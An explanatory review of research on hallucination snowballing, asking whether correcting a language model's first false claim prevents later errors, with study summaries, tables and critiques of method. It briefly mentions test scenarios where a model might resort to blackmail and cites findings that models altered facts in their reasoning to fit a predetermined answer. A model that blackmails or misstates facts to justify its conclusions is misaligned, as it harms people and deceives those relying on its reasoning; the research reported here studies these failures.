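# Correcting the first false claim: does it stop language models from adding further errors?

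## How a model builds on its own words, and what an early correction would have to do

A language model is a program that continues text. When people use one to answer questions, summarise subjects or write biographies, it often produces fluent but untrue statements, which researchers call hallucinations. An untrue statement near the start of an answer is especially worrying because the model writes the rest with that statement already in place. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where an early false statement leads a model to make further ones that it would not otherwise have made. If most later errors arise this way, correcting the first should prevent many of the rest. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with conflicting results.

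### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling), appends it, and repeats the step on the slightly longer text until a token comes up that marks the end. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per step:

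$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The prefix is the text written so far, and the continuation is what the model writes after it. The probability of the fiftieth token depends on the forty-nine tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them. An experimenter can therefore change a word in the prefix, give the text back to the model, and see what it writes next.

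A single token can change a model's answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model asked for the British head of state. It will tend to name Queen Elizabeth if it has just written that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it has written 2024. They also measured how the likely outcome shifts during an answer by sampling many new continuations from each token. On one question put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the correct answer (the actress Robin Tunney) stayed the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all the probability moved to a wrong one, Mia Sara.

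A false statement in the prefix works like the 2021 in that example. The text doesn't show which words were based on solid knowledge and which were guesses, so a wrong birthplace looks the same as a right one and becomes part of the evidence for predicting every later token.

To count such statements, researchers split a text into claims. A claim, often called an "atomic fact", is one checkable statement, such as a date of birth. Strictly, a claim is false when a reference source contradicts it, but most automatic scoring counts a claim as false whenever the source does not support it. Some claims counted as false in this literature are therefore true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, check each atomic fact against a Wikipedia page and then against search results, and count it as an error if neither supports it. Their labels matched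 the majority view of human annotators on 89% of 786 claims. An older method that used only a single Wikipedia page matched on 70%, largely because it counted true claims as errors when the page omitted them.

### Exposure bias, the older form of the worry

The idea that a model's own output might lead it into further errors predates chatbots. In 2015, researchers usually trained text generators to predict each word of a human-written text from the true words before it. When a trained model generated text, it had to predict each word from its own earlier words instead. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that an early mistake could put the model in a situation it had never met in training, where it would quickly make more mistakes. They proposed choosing at random, at each word of training, whether to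 give the model the true previous word or its own guess, and using its guesses more often as training went on. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias".

Researchers never settled how much harm exposure bias did. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave a model prefixes of human text in place of its own and scored the continuations for overlap with real text. If exposure bias were serious, the human prefixes should have produced much better continuations, and the gap should have widened with longer prefixes. The ratio between the scores for human and model prefixes stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 at every length tried. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*,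 concluded instead that errors do accumulate and make the text worse. Both papers measured the quality of text, and a well-written biography can score well on such measures even if it is wrong from its second sentence on.

Models can also now be trained on prefixes they wrote themselves. In on-policy distillation, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes as an established technique, a model writes its own answers and a stronger model supplies the preferred next token at each point. This reduces the mismatch Ranzato and colleagues described, but the model still depends on the prefix. Even a model with no exposure bias would condition on a false birthplace once it had written one.

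### Three kinds of downstream error

Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist:

> Elin Sørbakk was a Norwegian chemist. She studied in Berlin. She had to go abroad because the college in Bergen did not admit women. In Berlin she spent three years in the laboratory of Otto Reinholt. She married in 1902 and had four children.

Suppose also that, according to the reference source, she studied in Bergen, at a college that admitted women from the day it opened, and had two children. The first false claim is that she studied in Berlin. Any false claim after it is a downstream error, whether or not the Berlin claim contributed to it, and this text contains one of each kind.

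The sentence about the college justifies the false claim by giving a reason why Sørbakk would have gone to Berlin. The sentence about Reinholt elaborates on the false claim by adding details of a stay that never happened. Both are dependent claims, meaning that their content builds on an earlier claim. The claim about four children is an unrelated mistake, which the model could have made just as easily after a correct sentence about Bergen.

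Real answers show the same pattern. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) asked several models who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where the lamp was demonstrated.

If Bergen replaces Berlin and the model continues from there, the excuse about the college should disappear, since it is no longer needed. The four children will probably stay. The elaboration about her teacher is harder to prevent, because a sentence about him or her could still naturally come next. If the model has no reliable information about who taught chemistry in Bergen, it may invent a Bergen professor instead of a Berlin one, replacing one error with another.

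### What the benefit of repair is

Repair means replacing the first false claim, discarding everything the model wrote after it, and letting the model continue from the changed prefix. (If an editor changed Berlin to Bergen but kept the rest, the prefix would still contain Reinholt's laboratory, which points to Berlin.) Stopping means ending the text at or before a false or suspect claim. This prevents later errors because the model writes nothing more, but it also loses any true claims that would have followed, such as the marriage in 1902. Finding out whether repair prevents later errors takes an experiment.

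The quantity to measure is the number of later false claims when the first is left in place, minus the number when it is replaced and the text regenerated. Writing $N$ for the number of false claims after the first one:

$$\text{benefit} = \mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{first false claim kept}] - \mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{first false claim replaced}]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many continuations, because a model that samples its tokens writes something different each time. If the Berlin version averages 3.0 later false claims and the Bergen version 1.8, the benefit is 1.2 claims. The benefit can also be zero or negative. Neither count includes the corrected claim itself, because the experimenter removed that error by hand and counting it would inflate the benefit.

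A fair test must also account for length, because a continuation with half as many claims will usually have fewer false ones. It can either hold length steady or also report factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. A refusal to continue contains no false claims, so counting it as a success would make the repair look more effective than it is. Sadi and colleagues treated refusals as missing data for that reason. They also checked that their continuations were about equally long with and without the replacement.

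### Why a run of errors does not show it

False claims tend to come in runs, but a hard topic can produce runs even without snowballing. Suppose a model answers questions on two topics equally often, with 10% of its claims false on the familiar topic and 60% on the obscure one, and no claim influences the next. Across all its answers, the next claim is false 53% of the time after a false claim and 25% of the time after a true one. The risk is about twice as high after a false claim only because the topic is then probably the obscure one.

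Figures in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) show how much this matters in real text. In answers by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, 65% of the claims that came right after an unsupported claim were themselves unsupported, against 23% after a supported one, a ratio of 2.85. Chakrabarti then kept only answers containing both sorts of claim, to exclude topics on which the model got everything right or everything wrong, and the ratio fell to 1.71. Chakrabarti takes the remaining effect as proof that topic difficulty is not the cause, which seems too strong. Answers with both sorts of claim can still be mostly right or mostly wrong, and difficulty varies within an answer, since a model may have good information on a chemist's career and almost none on her childhood. The restriction also biases the ratio downward, because it removes every answer that was false from start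 to finish, and those are the longest runs of errors. So 1.71 is a better estimate than 2.85, but it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low.

The solution is to change the prefix while keeping the topic the same. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, did this on tasks where a program can compute every correct item in advance. They first found the usual association: when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. Longer prefixes also tend to contain more errors, so they then edited the prefixes directly, on a task that involves replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with the letter it pairs with. They made correct items wrong or wrong items correct, then had the model write the next item again. Introducing errors reduced accuracy more than fixing errors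 improved it. DNA sequences are very different from biographies, but in any study that plants an error in a correct text, the measured damage may likewise be larger than the benefit of correcting an error.

### The comparisons a good test needs

Even an experiment that edits the prefix can mislead if it compares only "before" with "after". A convincing test of repair would have five versions of each case:

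- The original text, kept as the model wrote it, rules out cases where there were no later errors to prevent.
- A correct replacement, with the text regenerated after it, rules out the possibility that the later errors would have come whatever the first claim was.
- A different wrong replacement (Vienna for Berlin, say) rules out the possibility that any change to the claim, true or false, would have helped as much.
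- A plain resample, in which Berlin stays and the model writes a new continuation from the same point, rules out the luck of a second draw.
- The same question asked alone, in a fresh session with no earlier answer in view, rules out missing knowledge as the source of the error.

The plain resample is probably the most important of the five comparisons. Researchers usually pick texts that went wrong, since those are the ones worth repairing. Suppose continuations from the Berlin sentence average two later false claims, with some having none and some five, and a researcher selects texts with at least three. New continuations from the same sentence will average two again, so the average appears to improve by at least one claim even though nothing was repaired. Sadi and colleagues selected in this way, keeping answers where at least one further claim built on the wrong fact, and they ran every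 comparison on the list except this one. Their models also ran at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so a resample would mostly have returned the same text. The comparison needs many randomly sampled continuations.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single text cannot show what caused what, and in their main experiments they drew 100 continuations for each sentence they examined in reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the same logic to pairs of sentences. It compares how often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is kept and when the earlier one is written afresh. In one mathematics problem, a sentence stating a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability of a later sentence that began the count. The same procedure could separate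 dependent claims from unrelated ones without relying on human judgment.

Macar and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with replacements that people write. In test scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the plan in the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of insertions that the model produced itself by resampling. These scenarios tested decisions, and facts may behave differently. But on an obscure topic, the model would not have written the correct fact itself, so the correction may influence the continuation less than the false claim did. The model can also bring back removed content. If "Berlin" is corrected to "Bergen", the text may still mention her return from Berlin two sentences later.

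### Three expectations

If an early false claim causes the later ones, correcting it should prevent many of them, and a correct replacement should work clearly better than a plain resample. Later errors may instead have their own causes. Zhao and colleagues propose one such cause, facts exhaustion, in which a model runs out of reliable knowledge and fills the remaining length with guesses. In that case, correcting the first false claim should change little else. A third possibility is that the course of an answer is set before a correction can take effect. Akarlar (2026) argues this in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, based on answers that split into true and false at the first generated token. If so, correcting a false claim after the model has finished generating it is too late to help much.

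## The view that one early false claim causes the next

On this view, most later errors are consequences of the first. In the text that models learn from, a false statement is usually followed by more text that agrees with it. Zhang and colleagues add that people publish final versions, not drafts, so training text contains few examples of authors correcting their own mistakes. Their evidence comes from short yes-or-no questions. Chakrabarti later looked for the same effect in answers of several paragraphs and concluded that it gets stronger as models get bigger.

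### Questions that force an early answer

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 questions, each with the same correct answer throughout:

- Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? (Always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? (Always no.)
- Given a list of twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? (Always no.)

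"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses questions whose correct answers were chosen so that a wrong answer would come with a claim that is easy to check, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight.

Like people, the models tended to answer yes-or-no questions before explaining. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of those from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. But the prime and flight questions take several steps to work out, and a model does only limited computation before each token. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that, for large enough numbers or flight maps, no model of this design could find the answer in a single step. The model therefore has to guess, and its guess becomes part of the prefix.

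The main example is the number 9677, which is prime. GPT-4 answered that it was not, and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not, so it seems to have been able to work out that the factorisation was wrong. Once GPT-4 had stated that 9677 was not prime, the natural next step was to give its factors, and any factorisation into smaller numbers would have been false.

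For every wrong answer, the researchers extracted the false claim from the explanation, presented it to the same model in a new session, and counted the claim as snowballed if the model rejected it.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 (primes, senators, flights) | False claims the model later rejected (same order) | Average rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 339, 153, 410 | 37%, 69%, 97% | 67% |
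| GPT-4 | 374, 435, 442 | 93%, 74%, 94% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 248, 265, 487 | 87%, 97%, 97% | 94% |

Results varied widely around these averages. GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all of its invented flights, which it could check against the list in the question, but only about a third of its invented factors.

### How much the separate questions prove

The main weakness of this check is that "no" was always the right response to the false claim. A model that answered "no" to every question about divisibility would score 100% without doing any arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models rejected true claims.

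This is a real possibility for the primes. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* looked at another group's test, which had also used only 500 primes. It added 500 composite numbers and found that each version of the models mostly made the same guess whatever the number. GPT-4's March 2023 version nearly always guessed "prime", and its June version nearly always guessed "composite". Zhang and colleagues' own rerun in March 2024 fits this pattern, since GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong.

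I would put more weight on the senator figures, which run from 69% to 97%, than on the prime figures. In one case GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. Asked about the two facts separately, it confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire but denied that he had attended the university, correctly naming Bowdoin College instead. A habit of answering "no" would not produce both answers.

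These are old models, and the researchers picked questions they expected the models to get wrong, so the average error rates of 60% to 83% are weak evidence about ordinary use. The design also makes the later error almost unavoidable, because a wrong "No, it is not prime" has no true explanation. After giving a false birthplace in a biography, however, a model can still write plenty of true things about the person. Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing happens in open-ended writing too, but they did not test it.

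### What helped and what didn't

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut GPT-3.5's average error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%, but LLaMA-2's stayed at 67%. The instruction helps because the model writes out its reasoning before it commits to an answer.

Working through the problem before answering did not remove snowballing from the answers that still went wrong. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 contained a claim that the model rejected when asked separately. One GPT-3.5 answer listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist. The benefit also mostly disappeared when each question combined three problems, such as asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Error rates rose back to 60% for GPT-3.5 and 57% for GPT-4, and the researchers found that the models were again answering before working anything out.

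Changing how the software picks tokens had much less effect. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to come up, left GPT-4's error rate between 82% and 83%. The researchers also tried beam search on LLaMA-2. This method extends several candidate texts in parallel (here, ten) and returns the most probable one, so it could in principle drop a text that began with a wrong answer in favor of one that began well. Errors fell from 50% to 35% on the primes but rose from 53% to 73% on the senators, and the average did not change.

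Many newer models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which should avoid the premature "yes" or "no". Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that a related problem persists. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. For some pairs, a model gave the same answer to both questions and changed the facts to fit, for example by citing a different release date for the same film. Under a strict definition, this kind of inconsistency affected 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, the worst model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning trace.

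These cases support only part of the snowballing view, in that they suggest models will misstate facts to fit a conclusion. But the altered date appears in the reasoning, before the written answer, so that answer cannot have caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models are biased towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning starts, though they acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead change which facts a model recalls.

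More direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that the performance of open models dropped by at least 31% when hallucinated statements were already in the context. Even with the image available, the models accepted false claims about it that they would otherwise have rejected. This shows that false text can make a model's answers worse, but answering questions about a picture is quite different from continuing a biography.

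### From one claim to the next in longer answers

Chakrabarti's study covers the kind of text Zhang and colleagues left out. Models from three open families (Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3) wrote long answers to factual prompts. A version of Claude with web search then split each answer into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. No human checked these labels.

As the previous section described, Qwen3-8B was more likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, even in mixed answers, which contained both kinds. Chakrabarti's larger point is that the ratio between these two rates rises with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values set during training). Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion. The table gives the figures for mixed answers, with the difference between the two rates added.

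| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with each increase in model size, but the difference stays at about 20 percentage points from 1.7B upwards. That is how much more likely a claim is to be unsupported when it follows an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. The ratio keeps rising because the risk after a supported claim keeps falling. I don't think this is good evidence that snowballing gets stronger with size, but it does suggest that snowballing doesn't weaken in larger models.

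Differences in difficulty within an answer could also produce ratios this large, and those differences remain in mixed answers. Suppose a model writes a passage on a chemist's career in which 15% of claims are unsupported, then an equally long passage on her childhood in which 60% are, and no claim affects any other. If we ignore the one pair of claims that spans the two passages, the next claim will be unsupported 51% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one, which almost exactly matches the Qwen3-8B figures.

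A gradual decline would not be enough to do this. If the unsupported share rose steadily from 21% to 42% over an answer, which is roughly what Chakrabarti found for Qwen3-8B, the ratio would be only about 1.05. So the alternative explanation works only if passages differ sharply in difficulty. That seems plausible for biographies, but these ratios can't show how much of the effect these differences explain.

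### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's abstract opens with the claim that "Bigger language models are less reliable." This is based on how quickly answers get worse, which Chakrabarti measured by estimating the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative increase by the end. On LongFact++, a set of prompts on many subjects, Qwen3-32B started at 11.1% and had a relative increase of 152.8%, while Qwen3-0.6B started at 63.0% and had a relative increase of 13.9%.

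Converting these into absolute rates gives a very different impression.

| Model (LongFact++) | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
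| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

The largest model is still more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the start, so it is the better choice for a user who wants fewer errors. Averaged over whole answers, 25% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 63% for the smallest model.

The paper's most striking figure is that this decline was 39 times as large for Qwen3-32B as for Qwen3-1.7B. It comes from biographies, where the share of unsupported claims rose, in relative terms, by 229.6% for the larger model and 5.8% for the smaller one. But the smaller model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so it had little room to get worse. In percentage points, the increases were about 32 and 5, a sixfold difference, and some of that is also because the smaller model started near the maximum.

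The claim still has some support. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim was unsupported rose from start to finish by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest model and about 3.1 for the largest. Odds are a fairer measure here because they don't understate the increase for a model that starts near 100% unsupported. On a third set of prompts, about people and things that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations, the share of Qwen3-32B's claims that were unsupported rose from 45% to about 85%, close to the smallest model's 92%. Larger models start with fewer unsupported claims but lose much of that advantage as the answer goes on, at least on obscure subjects. Snowballing would produce that pattern, but so would a model running out of things it has good information about.

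### Disagreement with a stronger model

To find out what happens between one error and the next, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, usually the largest in the same family. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token. For a token $x$, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the probability from the model under study and $p_O$ the probability from the stronger model. A large positive value means that the smaller model finds the token far more likely than the stronger one does, which is what we would expect of an invented detail.

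The invented chemist from the previous section, who studied in Bergen, can serve as an example here. The text so far is "She studied in", and for simplicity we assume there are only three possible next words.

| Next word | Smaller model | Stronger model | Disagreement $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin (false) | 20% | 1% | 3.0 |
| Bergen (true) | 30% | 59% | −0.7 |
| Norway (true but vaguer) | 50% | 40% | 0.2 |

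Weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, the average disagreement is 0.51. Chakrabarti calls this average the bias. The variance, which measures how widely disagreement is spread across the words, is 1.70, and Chakrabarti calls this the risk. The two add up exactly to the average squared disagreement:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

In the example, that is 0.26 + 1.70 = 1.96. The models agree fairly well on average, but the smaller one has a one in five chance of writing a word to which the stronger one gives almost no probability.

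In Chakrabarti's account of snowballing, a risk becomes a fixed part of the text when the model draws "Berlin". The model's uncertainty about its next word soon returns to normal, because fluent text about Berlin is easy to continue, but its disagreement with the stronger model lasts longer. During that stretch, the model writes confidently but is likely to make another error. As models grow from 1.7B to 14B parameters, risk's share of the total squared disagreement rises from 31% to 49%.

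The timing gives this account only weak support. After the first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty fell halfway back to its settled level in less than one token, while the risk took between 3.4 and 4.6 tokens. These answers contain roughly one claim every 30 tokens, so most of the extra risk is gone before the next claim. In Qwen3-8B, the risk (measured as a standard deviation) settled only 9% above its level just before the error, compared with 31% for the average disagreement. If anything lasts long enough to affect the next claim, it seems more likely to be the bias than the risk.

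Chakrabarti also checked how often, in the tokens between claims, the model was confident by its own measure but at high risk by the stronger model's. In Qwen3-14B, this state was 69% more common before a second unsupported claim than before a supported one. The difference was 15% in Qwen3-8B and between −4% and 12% in the other three models with enough data, so the evidence depends heavily on one model.

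### An intervention that lowers the risk

Chakrabarti then tested this account with an experiment. The stronger model ran alongside the smaller one. Whenever the stronger model's preferred token was one that the smaller model rated unusually low, the software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens:

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement. The $\lambda$ term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement is from that average, which reduces the risk. The $\nu$ term then moves the average back to where it was, so the bias stays the same. In a typical answer of about 256 tokens, the software intervened at 16 to 48 of them.

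The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. In Qwen3-8B it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%, and in OLMo-3-7B, the model with the smallest relative drop, from 60.6% to 39.4%. The answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models did not improve simply by writing less.

These figures are probably too high. There were only about 20 texts for each Qwen and OLMo model, and Chakrabarti reported the best of twelve settings for each model, so some of that setting's advantage will be luck. The direction of the effect is more believable, because when the adjustment began straight away, lowering the risk reduced errors in all six models at both strengths tried. Raising the risk did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, which suggests that a random disturbance would not have worked as well.

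Chakrabarti argues that the stronger model is not simply passing on what it has learned. The average disagreement between the two models stays fixed to within a tiny rounding error, so the smaller model has not moved closer to the stronger one overall. The method also suppresses words to which the stronger model gives a much higher probability than the smaller one does, along with words it considers unlikely. If the method were meant to leak the right answer, it would keep the words to which the stronger model gives the higher probability.

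I think this reply answers only the simplest version of the objection. In the Berlin example, halving the risk while holding the bias at 0.51 changes the probabilities to about 12% for Berlin, 4% for Bergen and 84% for Norway. The smaller model has not copied the stronger one's top answer, and Bergen has become much less likely. But a false answer is also less likely now, and the software could only make that change because the stronger model had rated each word. The stronger model also determines when it intervenes, so its knowledge still affects the answer even though the average is fixed.

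The example also suggests that there may have been fewer errors because the claims became vaguer. The method favours words on which the two models roughly agree, and these may often be safer and less specific. Counting claims would not reveal this change, because "She studied in Norway" and "She studied in Bergen" each count as one claim. Chakrabarti did not measure how specific the claims were.

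The experiment also never corrects the first false claim, which is a bigger problem for the question of repair. It adjusts the model's choices throughout the answer, so it might prevent errors that are unrelated to each other.

A second version of the experiment comes closer to testing this view. Chakrabarti took answers with two unsupported claims in a row and lowered the risk only in the gap between them, leaving the first claim in the text. In 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the strength of the adjustment, the model then wrote something other than an unsupported claim in the second position. So an uncorrected false claim does not make another one inevitable.

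But this version badly needs a plain resample, which it lacks, because Chakrabarti chose only texts whose second claim was unsupported, and a new draw alone would fix some of those. The earlier table gives a rough estimate of how many. In mixed answers from Qwen3-8B, half of the claims that followed an unsupported claim were fine, so drawing again might remove about 50% of the second errors. Lowering the risk removed 33% to 39%. For Qwen3-4B, the estimate is 40% and the observed reduction was about 51%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the estimate is 32% and the observed reduction was 21% to 28%. The chosen texts may be on harder topics than average, in which case drawing again would help less than these estimates suggest. Even so, the results are about what I would expect if lowering the risk did nothing beyond producing a new draw.

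### Later errors are harder to detect

Chakrabarti's last result is about detectors, which are programs that flag claims as probably false. One common method, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question many times and measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. For example, if the model names a different university each time, it is probably guessing.

Chakrabarti's detector scored each unsupported claim against 25 separate answers to the same prompt. Another program judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was highest when the answers were spread evenly over those three groups. Scores were 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first unsupported claim in an answer. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858), so the detector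 gave a weaker signal for most of the errors.

The paper's explanation is that the model has become confident in its false story, but there may be a simpler one. The model generated all 25 answers from the original prompt, without the first false claim in place. If only one answer places the chemist in Berlin, the other 24 won't mention her Berlin professor. They will all fall into the "neither" group, and this shared omission will make the score low. If this is right, the model could be very unsure about the professor and the detector would still miss it.

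A system that uses semantic entropy to correct errors automatically is more likely to catch the first false claim than later ones. This is a practical reason to check early, even if the first error didn't cause the others. The result doesn't show how well the detector works overall, because Chakrabarti gives no scores for supported claims to compare with.

### What this view predicts for early repair

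If one early false claim causes the next, replacing it with a true claim should prevent more later errors than plain resampling does. Replacing it with another false claim should help much less, because the model would then build on the new error. When Sadi and colleagues put in the true fact, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but they did not compare this with plain resampling.

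How much a correction should help depends on how far the influence of a false claim reaches. If Chakrabarti's figures for Qwen3-8B are entirely causal and each claim directly affects only the next, correcting a false claim makes the next claim 21 percentage points less likely to be unsupported, the one after that about 4 points less likely (21% of 21%), and the third about 1 point less likely. In total, that is about 0.27 fewer unsupported claims. If seven claims remained, we would expect about 2.5 of them to be unsupported instead of 2.7, a reduction of around 10%. It would also make little difference whether the correction came in the second sentence or the sixth, because the effect is nearly gone after two claims.

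The benefit would be much larger if a false claim kept its influence for as long as it stayed in the text. A wrong birthplace could affect what the model writes about the person's school, first job and the hometown where they retired. In that case an early correction would protect more of the answer than a late one. People usually mean this lasting influence when they talk about snowballing. But the claim-to-claim ratios only cover neighbouring claims, so they can't show whether it exists. To test for it, researchers would have to correct errors at different points in an answer and count the false claims at each distance after the correction.

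## The view that later errors have causes of their own

The later claims in a long answer are false more often than the early ones, and snowballing is only one possible reason. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check every claim in biographies from three commercial systems, and the share of correct claims fell towards the end in all three. They suggested that errors might spread from earlier claims, but also that the early claims might be easier. Training text mentions a person's nationality and profession far more often than the name of a teacher, for example. If that explains most of the decline, correcting the first false claim would prevent few of the later errors.

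Language models are less accurate about obscure people than about well-known ones. In the same study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for people who often appear in training text to 16% for the rarest. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that don't exist, treats the link between rarity and fabrication as well established. It is harder to show that claims about a single person become more obscure as a text goes on, and that this causes the later errors.

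### The decline in GPT-4o's biographies

Zhao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore studied this problem in May 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about the 183 people in Min and colleagues' set, using greedy decoding and varying only the length they asked for. Factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. Precision fell less for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

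These averages don't show where the decline happens. If claims come at an even rate and the longer biographies simply extend the shorter ones, about 5.5% of claims are false in the first hundred words, 10% in the second hundred and 11% in the next three hundred. The error rate nearly doubles after the first hundred words and then barely rises, which looks more like the result of opening claims being easier to get right than a steady loss of accuracy.

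Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline:

- Error propagation, their term for snowballing.
- Long context, in which the model finds it harder to stay accurate as the text it conditions on grows.
- Facts exhaustion, or running out of reliable knowledge.

### Do false claims predict later ones?

To look for error propagation, they turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every unsupported claim, and measured its autocorrelation. This number shows how far a false claim at one position predicts a false claim $k$ positions later:

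$$r_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k} e_i\,e_{i+k} \Big/ \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the value for claim $i$ minus the biography's average, and $n$ is the number of claims. A result of 0 means no relationship, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

For GPT-4o, the autocorrelation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight apart. Between neighbours, it was about the same for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Neither model showed a clear relationship at longer distances.

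Because the formula subtracts each biography's own average, a false claim does not look predictive merely because the person is obscure. The formula does not correct for differences in difficulty within a biography, or for how sentences are split into claims. Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies. If a sentence says that Sørbakk, the invented chemist, spent three years in Reinholt's Berlin laboratory, a checker will split it into several claims, and a single mistake will make most of them false. Part of the 0.1 may therefore come from counting one error more than once.

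### Planting an error in the first sentence

Autocorrelation can't establish cause, so Zhao and colleagues also had a model introduce a small factual error into the first sentence of each biography. For example, it changed the birth date in "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" to July 14, 1943. They then gave GPT-4o either the original sentence or the false one and told it to leave that sentence unchanged and complete the biography accurately.

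| Opening sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first | Claims after the first sentence | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% | 60.4 | about 5.6 |
| With planted error | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% | 58.6 | about 5.2 |

The last column is a product of averages, so it is approximate. The biographies with a planted error had slightly fewer false claims after it, partly because they were shorter. They also had fewer true claims, about 53.4 compared with 54.8.

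In one case, the planted error placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o's next sentence described his long-running show on a Cleveland station, and the biography ended by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. It never mentioned Cincinnati again. The new version also happened to leave out his birth date, which had been wrong in the original.

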